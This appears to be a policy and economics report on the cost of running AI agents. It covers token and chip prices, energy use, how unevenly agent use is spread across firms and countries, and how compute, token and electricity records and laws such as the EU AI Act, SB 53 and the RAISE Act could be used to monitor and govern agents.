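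At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but left their weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). For these subscribers, the weekly allowance is now the limit most likely to stop an always-on agent. Owners who pay by the token can generally keep their agents running, so weekly limits mainly restrict how much agent work a flat fee buys.

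Chip rental prices are a more direct sign of scarcity, but in autumn 2026 the evidence from them was mixed. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, although the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

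In late November, the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52 an hour, while the rent for the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Some chips may have been scarce while others went unsold, but these reports don't point to a general shortage.

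Even a sharp rise in chip rents would add little to the cost of an accepted result. In Epoch AI's long-context case, a Blackwell chip running Kimi K2.6 without caching handles about 19,000 tokens per second. At a rent of $9.52 an hour, a million tokens cost 14 cents, or about 52 cents for a model that needs 3.75 times as much hardware. A 20% rise in rent would add at most about $1 to the cost of the example agent's shift, which is equal to the cost of 30 seconds of the engineer's time.

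### Doing the same work for less

The ride-hailing company Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Uber then cut the cost of each request. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, reports that weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April.

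Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, breaks spending down into six factors:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Uber wants the first two to grow and tries to reduce the others. With the model held constant, Uber's cost per thousand requests fell almost 34% from its peak, and its cost per session fell 52%.

Uber's most effective default was to give subagents a cheaper model, while the main agent still planned and judged results. Uber also compacts conversations at 400,000 tokens, even when the model can take a million, and loads tool descriptions only when an agent needs them. Previously, descriptions of more than 100 tools could add 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to every request.

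If the example agent carried an extra 60,000 tokens in each of its 90 calls, it would read 5.4 million more tokens per shift, more than half its usual total. Those tokens would add only about $1.08 to the bill if charged as cache reads on Fable 5.2. By Couch's factors, they would add about 210 Wh to a shift that uses 593 Wh. Trimming context may therefore reduce electricity use by a larger percentage than it reduces the bill.

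Uber's agents can also write a short script that queries a database and returns only a summary. For one very wide table, this cut use from 1.4 million tokens to 900. In another case, an agent with a map of the company's data found the right answer in 38 seconds, while one without it searched for 20 minutes and got it wrong. These examples come from Uber, which has an interest in presenting them well, but they show how much of an agent's consumption can be waste.

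How far a smaller model can replace a larger one depends on the cost of checking the work. Suppose Fable 5.2 succeeds on 90% of shifts. Each shift costs $7.12 in tokens on Fable and $0.16 on OpenAI's small model Luna, plus $1.50 for tools on either. If an engineer spends $60 worth of time checking each shift's work, Luna has to succeed at least 81% of the time to be cheaper per accepted result. If tests check the work for free, Luna needs a success rate of only 17%.

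Companies appear to be switching to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, based on spending by US businesses that use its payment platform, reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff.

Businesses were especially reluctant to pay for the most expensive model, Fable 5. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, it cost them about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. In July they spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on Sol, which means they used less than half as many tokens.

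Charging only for completed work could move some of the risk to providers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge business customers this way, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. OpenAI would then absorb the cost of failed attempts, although customers would probably still have to check what it counted as complete.

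### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it, which can cancel out some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold (reported in Fortune, 2026). Spending therefore grew about 2.75-fold.

Cheaper tokens probably didn't cause all of that growth. Bain's analysts attributed it partly to companies upgrading to new models and to agents using more tokens per query. Some companies would have made those changes even if prices had stayed the same. The figures show that efficiency gains didn't reduce spending, but not how much the price cuts raised use.

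The data for 2026 suggest that spending is growing more slowly. Ramp found that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. At the lower price, businesses would have to use about 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. Spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% in August, though holidays may explain part of that.

Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that by October, total AI spending had risen 1.65% in a month to a new peak, and the top 1% were spending more again. SemiAnalysis had judged that the heaviest customers, who provide most of the revenue, were unlikely to cut back in 2026. So far, rising use seems to have roughly offset lower prices, without the rapid growth in spending that Bain observed.

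Electricity use can rise even when spending stays level. If businesses use 69% more tokens and the energy per token stays the same, electricity use also rises by 69%. The actual increase should be smaller, because part of the price fall came from switching to smaller models, which use less energy. Uber's savings could lead to the same rebound in use, since a lower cost per request makes it easier to justify more requests.

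### Fewer agents or cheaper models

The number of agents a budget can support depends on which model they use. At current prices, $100 a day buys about 14 of the example agent's shifts on Fable 5.2, 44 on GPT-6.2 Sol or 625 on Luna. An owner whose budget is cut can keep the same number of agents by moving them to a cheaper model, as long as the work remains good enough. The fall in frontier models' share of tokens suggests that many businesses are doing this.

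A shortage of chips or power can limit the number of agents directly, but using smaller models eases that limit because each agent then needs less hardware. Owners can't switch to smaller models for tasks that only a frontier model can do, so high prices reduce the number of agents doing those tasks, and the owners with the least valuable uses drop out first.

Human working hours seem to limit agents more than token prices do. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked evenly all week, it would be about 14%. List prices are generally no higher on Sundays, and providers have more spare capacity then, so cost is unlikely to explain the low Sunday use.

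Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That seems right, although the falling Sunday share doesn't prove that autonomous use is shrinking. If total use grew by more than 56% over the period, Sunday use grew as well. Some autonomous agents also run mainly during the working week because people create their tasks then. Medisetty reports that automated agents start a growing share of Uber's sessions, but many of them investigate bugs or review code that engineers submit.

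Sunday's 6.3% share of weekly tokens also limits how much of these businesses' token use can come from nonstop agents. An agent that works evenly all week uses a seventh of its tokens on Sunday, so such agents can account for at most 44% of the total. They would reach 44% only if all other use stopped on Sundays, so their true share is probably far lower.

If a person must spend half an hour checking each agent's shift, one person working eight hours a day can supervise 16 agents that each work one shift a day. A billion such agents would need about 62 million full-time checkers. Cheaper tokens wouldn't reduce that number, but automatic tests and spot checks could reduce it greatly.

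## Finding out who can afford to run agents

Most businesses in rich countries can afford an agent, but that doesn't determine who will run most of them. Ownership of chips, supply of models, spending on agents, and the agents' activity can each be concentrated to a different degree. A few companies could own most of the chips and rent them to millions of people, or nearly everyone could have an agent while a few firms ran most of the heavily used ones.

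| What may be concentrated | Available data | Useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip sales, data centres' power capacity, cloud spending | Share of the largest few owners or users |
| Model providers | Business payment records, traffic on services such as OpenRouter | Share of the largest few providers |
| Spending on agents | Company disclosures, payment records | Share of the top 1% of firms, spending per person |
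| Agents' activity | Providers' logs of tokens and running time | Share of the top 1% of users |

The Gini index summarises a distribution in one number, from 0 if everyone uses the same amount to 1 if one user accounts for all the use.

Comparing the median user with the heaviest users can't replace these measures. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long Codex worked for each OpenAI employee per day. In June 2026, the median was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, roughly equal to three agents working day and night. Each employee in the top 1% therefore ran at least 28 times as much agent work as the median employee, but the group's share of the total depends on the average across all employees. That share would be at least 14% if the average was 5 hours and at least 7% if it was 10.

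### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share of the world total at about a quarter and Meta's at about 10%.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google rents out many of its own, some of them to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used, regardless of who owned the chips. The shares below are those estimates as fractions of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. The xAI figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier article.

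| Developer | H100 equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | not given | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The DeepMind and Meta figures depend on guesses about how much computing power their parent companies reserve for advertising and recommendations.

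Together, the five developers used about 6.2 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were running. That total assumes that chips start running three months after sale. If installation took six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used just over half. Epoch AI's conclusion that they used less than half is therefore likely but not certain.

OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share. By Epoch AI's estimates, their combined computing power grew about fivefold in 2025, from 0.59 to 2.93 million H100 equivalents, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch AI illustrates where a smaller difference could lead:

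share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Here the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple that computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Their growth would have to slow before then unless chip production accelerated, because they would be running out of other companies' chips to take over.

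A single deal can quickly shift a large block of computing capacity from one leading developer to another without changing who owns the chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud spending in 2025.

These shares include research and training, so they don't measure who runs agents. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and development.

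Market shares among model providers are harder to establish. One industry estimate ranks Anthropic first in sales to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch AI accepts that ranking but treats the estimated shares with caution. Among consumers, ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, which also found that people were starting to use a wider range of models and products.

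### What different budgets buy

The highest known spending per person is at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. As recently as mid-August, the median was just over $600, according to Fortune (2026). This fourfold rise fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

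The table converts these budgets into example agents at $1 per million tokens, so an agent that never idles costs $30 a day.

| Budget | Dollars per day | Agents that never idle | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's heaviest users | 23,000 | 770 | 2,300 a day |
| OpenAI's median researcher, November 2026 | 2,400 | 80 | 240 a day |
| OpenAI's median researcher, August 2026 | 600 | 20 | 60 a day |
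| Apple's reported allowance for some engineers | 300 | 10 | 30 a day |
| $200 monthly subscription | 6.60 | 0.2 | 20 a month |
| $20 monthly subscription | 0.66 | 0.02 | 2 a month |

The researchers probably don't run that many separate agents. A coding agent working nonstop can use 4 to 15 times as many tokens as the example agent, so $2,400 might pay for between 5 and 20 coding agents.

The subscription rows show what the fee would buy at list prices, but a subscription can provide more, up to the plan's usage limits. The choice of model matters even more. On GPT-6 Luna, an example agent that never idled would cost about $15 a month, so a $20 budget would cover it.

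### The same bill at different incomes

Annual output per person is roughly $90,000 in the United States and $3,000 in India. Token prices are generally the same in both countries.

| Use of the example agent | Cost per year | Share of US output per person | Share of Indian output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never idle, at $1 per million tokens | $11,000 | 12% | 365% |
| One shift a day, at $1 per million tokens | $3,650 | 4% | 122% |
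| One shift a day, GPT-6.2 Sol | $820 | 0.9% | 27% |
| $20 monthly subscription | $240 | 0.3% | 8% |
| One shift a day, GPT-6 Luna | $58 | 0.06% | 2% |

Output per person is higher than most people's take-home income, so agents are less affordable than they appear in the table. Comparisons of living standards usually adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, but this adjustment doesn't apply to tokens bought in dollars.

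A business would compare the agent with wages instead. Spread over 250 working days, output per person is $360 a day in the United States and $12 in India. If a $10 agent shift replaced a full day of average work, it would save an American firm $350 and an Indian firm $2. Any time spent checking the result could wipe out the Indian firm's saving. Many businesses in poor countries may therefore have little reason to use an expensive agent even if they can afford one.

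### Why agents might become concentrated

When chips are scarce, they tend to go to whoever will pay most. If a shortage raised the price of a shift from $10 to $20, the Indian firm in the example would stop using agents, while the American firm would still save $340 a day. The chips would move to the richer country even though the agents did the same work in both.

Heavy use by a small group could cause such a shortage. By the lower estimate given earlier, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 190 million example agents on a model the size of Kimi K2.6. That is enough to give 190 million people one agent each, or to supply 2.4 million people who each have the budget of OpenAI's median researcher. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in early 2026, although prices both rose and fell that autumn.

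Large customers can also reserve capacity years ahead, so a small business that needs chips at short notice has to choose from what remains. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031. According to Epoch AI's reading of CoreWeave's accounts, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

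AI companies have a further advantage because they can serve their own staff first. Johnston and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its employees use, whereas outside subscribers have usage limits. OpenAI also pays only the cost of running the models for its employees. At the 50% gross margin that Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, $2,400 of use at list prices would cost the company $1,200.

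Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine what such differences could mean for people and organisations. They distinguish inequality in availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents they can run). They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because someone with many agents can delegate work as if directing a workforce, and because agents can compete directly with one another, for example by negotiating or bidding on their owners' behalf.

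More agents don't always bring a proportionate advantage. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several weaker agents outperformed one stronger agent, especially if they used different models or tools. But when agents are very similar, their results increasingly overlap as more are added, so each new agent contributes much less. An owner with 80 copies of the same agent may therefore have far less than 80 times the advantage of an owner with one, unless the owner has 80 separate jobs for them.

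The harm from inequality also depends on the task. An agent that fills in a benefits claim is equally useful whatever agents other people have, but an agent that negotiates is less useful if the other side has a better one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents do predictably worse in negotiations. One proposed remedy is to certify agents' abilities so that owners can choose to deal only with agents of similar strength.

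The same paper leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality. Online platforms already have great power over their users, and agents acting for those users could reduce it. That seems plausible for tasks such as comparing prices, where even a modest agent could save a lot of searching. It seems less plausible if the platform can block the agent or limit the data it sees. Sharp and colleagues likewise warn that companies controlling access to software and databases could become gatekeepers.

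### Why agents might spread

The main argument against lasting concentration is that prices fall quickly. If the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, the time needed to close a price or income gap is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(13)

Output per person is 30 times higher in the United States than in India, a difference that falling agent prices would offset in about 1.3 years. An agent that costs 4% of US output per person today would therefore cost 4% of Indian output per person in early 2028. Running an agent continuously now costs about 46 times as much as a $20 subscription, but would cost the same as that subscription in a year and a half.

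Prices haven't always fallen that fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At the minimum rate this implies, about 3.3-fold a year, a 30-fold gap would take nearly three years to close.

On this view, poorer users get the same agents as richer users, but one to three years later. For tasks like form-filling, the delay is a temporary inconvenience. It matters more when poorer users compete directly with richer ones, who will have moved on to better agents by then.

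Open-weight models, which anyone can download, shorten the delay for some users. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in December. Any company with enough chips can offer such a model, so its original developer can't easily raise the price or cut users off.

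Free weights don't necessarily make an agent cheap to run. At Moonshot's prices, the example agent costs more on Kimi K3.1 Pro than on OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Sol. Sharp and colleagues point out that open weights shift the constraint to chips, engineering and expertise, which richer organisations also have more of.

People can run a model at home without a provider. Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If such a card costs $2,000 and lasts four years, it costs $500 a year before electricity. One shift a day on Luna costs $58 a year, so about nine owners would have to share the card to match that price. Local hardware is more attractive to people who value privacy, want to avoid usage limits or already own a suitable card. For someone in a poor country, the price of the card may be a larger barrier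 than the price of tokens.

### What usage data show

Agent use is highly concentrated. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual OpenAI users used Codex in the four weeks before 11 June 2026, but Codex produced 16.5% of the whole group's output tokens. The average Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as many output tokens from Codex as the average individual user got from ChatGPT.

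Counting only output tokens understates the difference because agents process so many input tokens. The last two rows below assume that Codex has the same mix of tokens as the example agent and that a ChatGPT conversation has eight input tokens per output token, which is Epoch AI's ratio for general use.

| Measure | Codex's share among individual users |
|---|---|
| Active users | under 1% |
| Output tokens | 16.5% |
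| Token bill at GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices | about 30% |
| All tokens | about 85% |

This small group's share of the bill is probably the best guide to how much of the provider's resources it uses, because most of the tokens agents read are cheap cache reads.

Price doesn't seem to be the main reason that so few people use agents. OpenAI had already opened Codex to free accounts by then, though with limited usage. In organisations, where the employer usually pays, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of output tokens. Use was also uneven within professions. Among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but its share of the average engineer's tokens was only 26.8%, because many engineers didn't use it at all.

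OpenAI's own staff offer a better test, since they face neither a price nor a usage limit. Nearly all of them use Codex, so free access and encouragement, including training sessions, seem to help agents spread. Yet the heaviest users ran 28 times as much agent work as the median employee, presumably because of both their jobs and how they work. About 29% of the staff who use Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point in a week, while roughly two thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

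These figures exclude agents started by batch scripts, so they may miss some of the most autonomous use. OpenAI's employees also know the tools unusually well.

Agent use is broadening in some respects. The number of people outside software development who used Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Both groups started small. Inside OpenAI, running time grew by a larger percentage among lighter users, but the heaviest users added the most hours. The gap in hours therefore widened, and demand for chips depends on hours rather than percentage growth.

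Research papers show a similar spread over a longer period. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) tracked which institutions' papers used language models. At first, a few institutions accounted for almost all use of each type of large model (a Gini index close to 1), but use then spread. The index for smaller, older language models has stayed near 0.81 since 2018, so even a mature and inexpensive technology can remain very unevenly used.

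In the same study, countries with a 10-percentage-point higher share of open-weight use had 20% to 33% higher output per person, depending on the year. This complicates the argument that open weights mainly help poorer countries. Richer countries may find it easier to run open models because they have more chips and engineers. The study covers only published research, and a correlation between countries can't show whether open models helped any of them.

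General chatbot use differs less between countries than income does. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in September 2025 that use per person was about 0.7% higher for each 1% increase in income per person. At that rate, a country with 30 times the income per person of another would have about 11 times the use per person. Agents cost far more to run than chatbots, so their use may follow income more closely.

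OpenRouter traffic can't show who runs the agents, because one account may belong to a hobbyist and another to a company serving thousands of customers. Users who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in it. A provider could give a much better measure of concentration by publishing the share of agent tokens used by its top 1% of paying customers, with companies and individuals listed separately.

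The data so far are consistent with price mattering less than jobs, skills and employers in determining who uses agents. That could change if agents come to need less checking, because the number a person runs would then depend much more on how many they can afford.

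## Using compute and energy records to govern agents

Companies already keep records of the chips, tokens and electricity that agents use. A regulator could use these records to notice when someone starts running agents on a large scale, but none of them shows how many agents are running. The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York don't require anyone to report how much computation goes into running agents.

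### What each record shows

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre owner, cloud provider | The most agents a site could run | What the chips are doing |
| Operations | Model provider | Arithmetic done in training or in serving users | Memory use, which often limits agents |
| Tokens | Model provider | Use by each account, split into three kinds of token | How many agents share an account |
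| Kilowatt-hours | Data-centre owner, grid operator | A site's total load | Which customer, model or task used the power |
| Agents | Agent operator | How many agents there are and what they can access | How much computation they use, unless the operator also has the bills |

These records often belong to different companies. A firm might run 500 agents on Claude, which Anthropic serves from chips it rents from Google. The firm knows how many agents it has, Anthropic knows how many tokens they use, and Google knows how much power the data center draws. A regulator would need all three records to estimate how much electricity the agents use.

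Token counts seem to be the most useful single record. Providers can attribute them to a customer without reading anyone's messages. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no such record with a provider.

### What the law requires now

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, providers can base the figure on computational resources if they don't know the energy use.

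The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show compliance, includes a form for reporting the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For running the model, companies report only the number of operations needed for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on specified hardware. According to a footnote, the energy used in running a model depends on more than the model itself.

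Multiplying the benchmark result by the number of tokens served would give a rough total for operations, but the form doesn't include that number. A benchmark with a short prompt would also miss most of what an agent does, since the example agent reads about 250 tokens for each one it writes. The authorities see the form only if they request it, and they must keep it confidential.

The gap may narrow. Bundesnetzagentur says the detailed requirements for documenting energy use are still undefined because the technical standards aren't ready. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted companies on how to measure energy in both training and everyday use, and is considering an energy label for AI. According to Enlit, the European Environment Agency says running models accounts for 80% to 90% of AI computing, most of it on commercial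 models whose energy data are undisclosed.

A separate EU law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the data-centre industry association EUDCA, lists 31 data points, including electricity, water, waste heat, server capacity and data traffic, but none covers tokens, models or agents.

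Data traffic would reveal little about agents, even at large scale. At about four bytes per token, a million example agents that never idle would send 120 terabytes of text a day, about as much as 40,000 hours of high-definition video.

The Commission is now adding a label to this reporting. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which grades sites from A to G on PUE and on water use, with the first labels due by August 2027. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the Commission has since approved the scheme, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and Council.

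The label will be a poor measure of how well a site uses its electricity. If agents in an efficient building needlessly reread their full history every half hour, the site could still earn an A, because PUE measures only the overhead. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticized an earlier draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment. According to Linklaters, a review due by the end of 2028 may consider adding measures of equipment performance and some auditing of the reported data.

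California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate AI developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that lawmakers aligned the set of models the law covers with California's.

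Both laws are relevant to agents because they require reporting on a developer's internal use of its own models. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to a California Legislature analysis. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a similar duty in New York from January 2027. New York also requires reports of serious safety incidents to state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

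These summaries concern risk, so a developer could comply without stating how many agents it runs or how many tokens they use. The public also won't see the summaries. Another California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* notes that the law exempts safety incident reports from public records requests.

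### Training thresholds and inference

Legislators based thresholds on training computation because developers can estimate it before releasing a model, and because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Ord has also argued that inference scaling weakens such thresholds. Inference scaling improves a model's results by giving it more computation each time it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A training threshold works best if a model's abilities are mostly fixed when training ends. If a developer can train a model below the threshold and compensate with more computation when running it, the threshold no longer separates more capable systems from less capable ones. The same model can also be much more capable for a user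 with a large budget than it was in tests before release.

Developers also use inference during training. They have a model attempt many problems and then train it on the successful attempts. California's law counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which should include much of this inference. The law is less clear about computation that another model used to generate training data.

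Ord's argument seems right, but cost limits how far it applies. A developer pays for training once, while extra inference adds to the cost of every task. If a model needed 100 times the computation per task to match a larger one, a shift of the example agent would cost $1,000 instead of $10. Few owners would pay that, though it is less than half of the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher already uses. Training thresholds are therefore still a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine first, but they are a poor guide to what a wealthy user can do with a model.

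A compute threshold for running agents would need its own counting rule, because including cache reads can raise the total 25-fold. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A million example agents that never idle process 1.2 trillion tokens of fresh input and output a day. If only those tokens count, the agents would reach 10²⁶ operations in 140 to 830 days. If cache reads also count, as though the chips had processed them again, the agents would reach it in 6 to 33 days.

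Once a population of agents is large, energy records are also more informative about running models than about training them. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 100,000 megawatt-hours, assuming H100 chips that run at 40% of a rated 10¹⁵ operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. A million example agents that never idle would use that much in about two months. The EU form covers the energy used for training but not for running agents.

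### What an electricity meter can detect

A million example agents that never idle draw about 69 megawatts (MW), as much as a large data centre. A site of that size needs a building and a grid connection, so it would be hard to hide. Ten thousand such agents draw only 0.7 MW, less than 1% of the load at a 100-MW site, and ordinary changes in demand there would conceal it.

The EU's reporting threshold is close to this smaller number. At a PUE of 1.2, an example agent's computing equipment draws about 57 watts, so 500 kilowatts of fully used equipment could support about 8,700 agents. An operator could run that many in a small data centre without having to report, or split a larger population among several such sites.

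The number of agents is unclear even when the load is obvious. The table shows how many example agents could account for a reading of 69 MW if the site ran nothing else.

| Assumption | Average draw per agent | Agents at 69 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Never idle, 55 Wh per million tokens | 69 W | 1 million |
| Never idle, 20 Wh per million tokens | 25 W | 2.8 million |
| Never idle, 100 Wh per million tokens | 125 W | 550,000 |
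| Never idle, 1,680 Wh per million tokens | 2,100 W | 33,000 |
| One shift a day, 55 Wh per million tokens | 23 W | 3 million |
| Mostly dormant, 55 Wh per million tokens | 0.7 W | 100 million |

The same reading could come from a training run or a chatbot. More frequent readings might help identify training, because thousands of chips working on one training run often pause and restart together, which makes the load jump. Distinguishing agents from chatbots would be much harder, since both use the same machines to run the same models. The EU's database wouldn't help with either distinction because it collects annual totals.

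The 1,680 Wh in the fourth row comes from the labour-based method, which gives about 30 times as much energy per token as usage logs do. That gap would be a serious problem for a rule based on energy use. Suppose a legislature wanted to require a licence for running more than a million busy agents. It would set the limit at 69 MW based on usage logs, or at 2.1 GW based on the labour method. If it chose 2.1 GW and the logs were right, a company could run 30 million agents without a licence. If it chose 69 MW and the labour method was right, companies running as few as 33,000 agents would need one.

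Better data could shrink this error, but the public databases aren't meant to supply it. Bahi says TokWatt isn't intended for regulatory or compliance reporting. A rule would also have to define the measurement boundary, or companies could report less energy by counting only their accelerators.

### How a fixed limit ages

A limit that is strict today can soon allow far more agents. Suppose one rule applies to anyone who spends more than $10,000 a day on agents and another to anyone whose agents draw more than 1 MW. The table shows how many example agents could run nonstop within each limit if their capability stayed at today's level.

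| Limit and yearly improvement | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a day, costs fall 13-fold | 330 | 4,300 | 56,000 | 730,000 |
| $10,000 a day, costs fall 3.3-fold | 330 | 1,100 | 3,600 | 12,000 |
| 1 MW, energy falls 13-fold | 14,500 | 190,000 | 2.5 million | 32 million |
| 1 MW, energy falls 1.4-fold | 14,500 | 21,000 | 29,000 | 41,000 |

The 13-fold and 3.3-fold rates are the price declines given earlier, and energy may not fall as quickly as prices. The last row includes only chip improvements, so the true figure for energy probably lies between the last two rows.

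A legislature could lower the limit automatically each year, but it would have to guess how fast costs will fall. If it assumed a 13-fold fall each year and costs fell only 3.3-fold, the limit would be about 15 times too low after two years. Giving a regulator the power to revise the limit seems safer. MultiState reports that New York's new office may add reporting requirements and that fees on developers will fund the office.

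A limit on spending or power would gradually stop covering agents as they become cheaper to run. Some loosening may be acceptable, because an agent that seems remarkable today may be ordinary in three years, and defences may have improved. But a thousand agents that can break into computer networks don't become less dangerous when they become cheaper.

### Customer checks, internal reports and identifiers

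Cloud providers could check who their large customers are, much as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would apply to training, but a similar check could cover anyone who rents enough chips to run many agents.

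A check designed to find large training runs would miss ten thousand agents, because they can run on few chips. A million example agents need about 18,000 Blackwell chips, according to the capacity estimate based on Kimi K2.6 without caching, and ten thousand need about 180, or two and a half racks. With good caching, the ten thousand might fit in a third of a rack.

Most agent operators buy tokens from a model provider instead of renting chips, so the cloud company can identify only the provider. Checks by model providers would therefore work much better than checks by cloud companies. Ten thousand of the example agents, running without idling, are barely noticeable on an electricity meter, but at $1 per million tokens they cost about $110 million a year. Any provider would know a customer of that size. On GPT-6 Luna, the same agents would cost only about $1.8 million a year, which is easier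 to split among accounts or hide behind a reseller.

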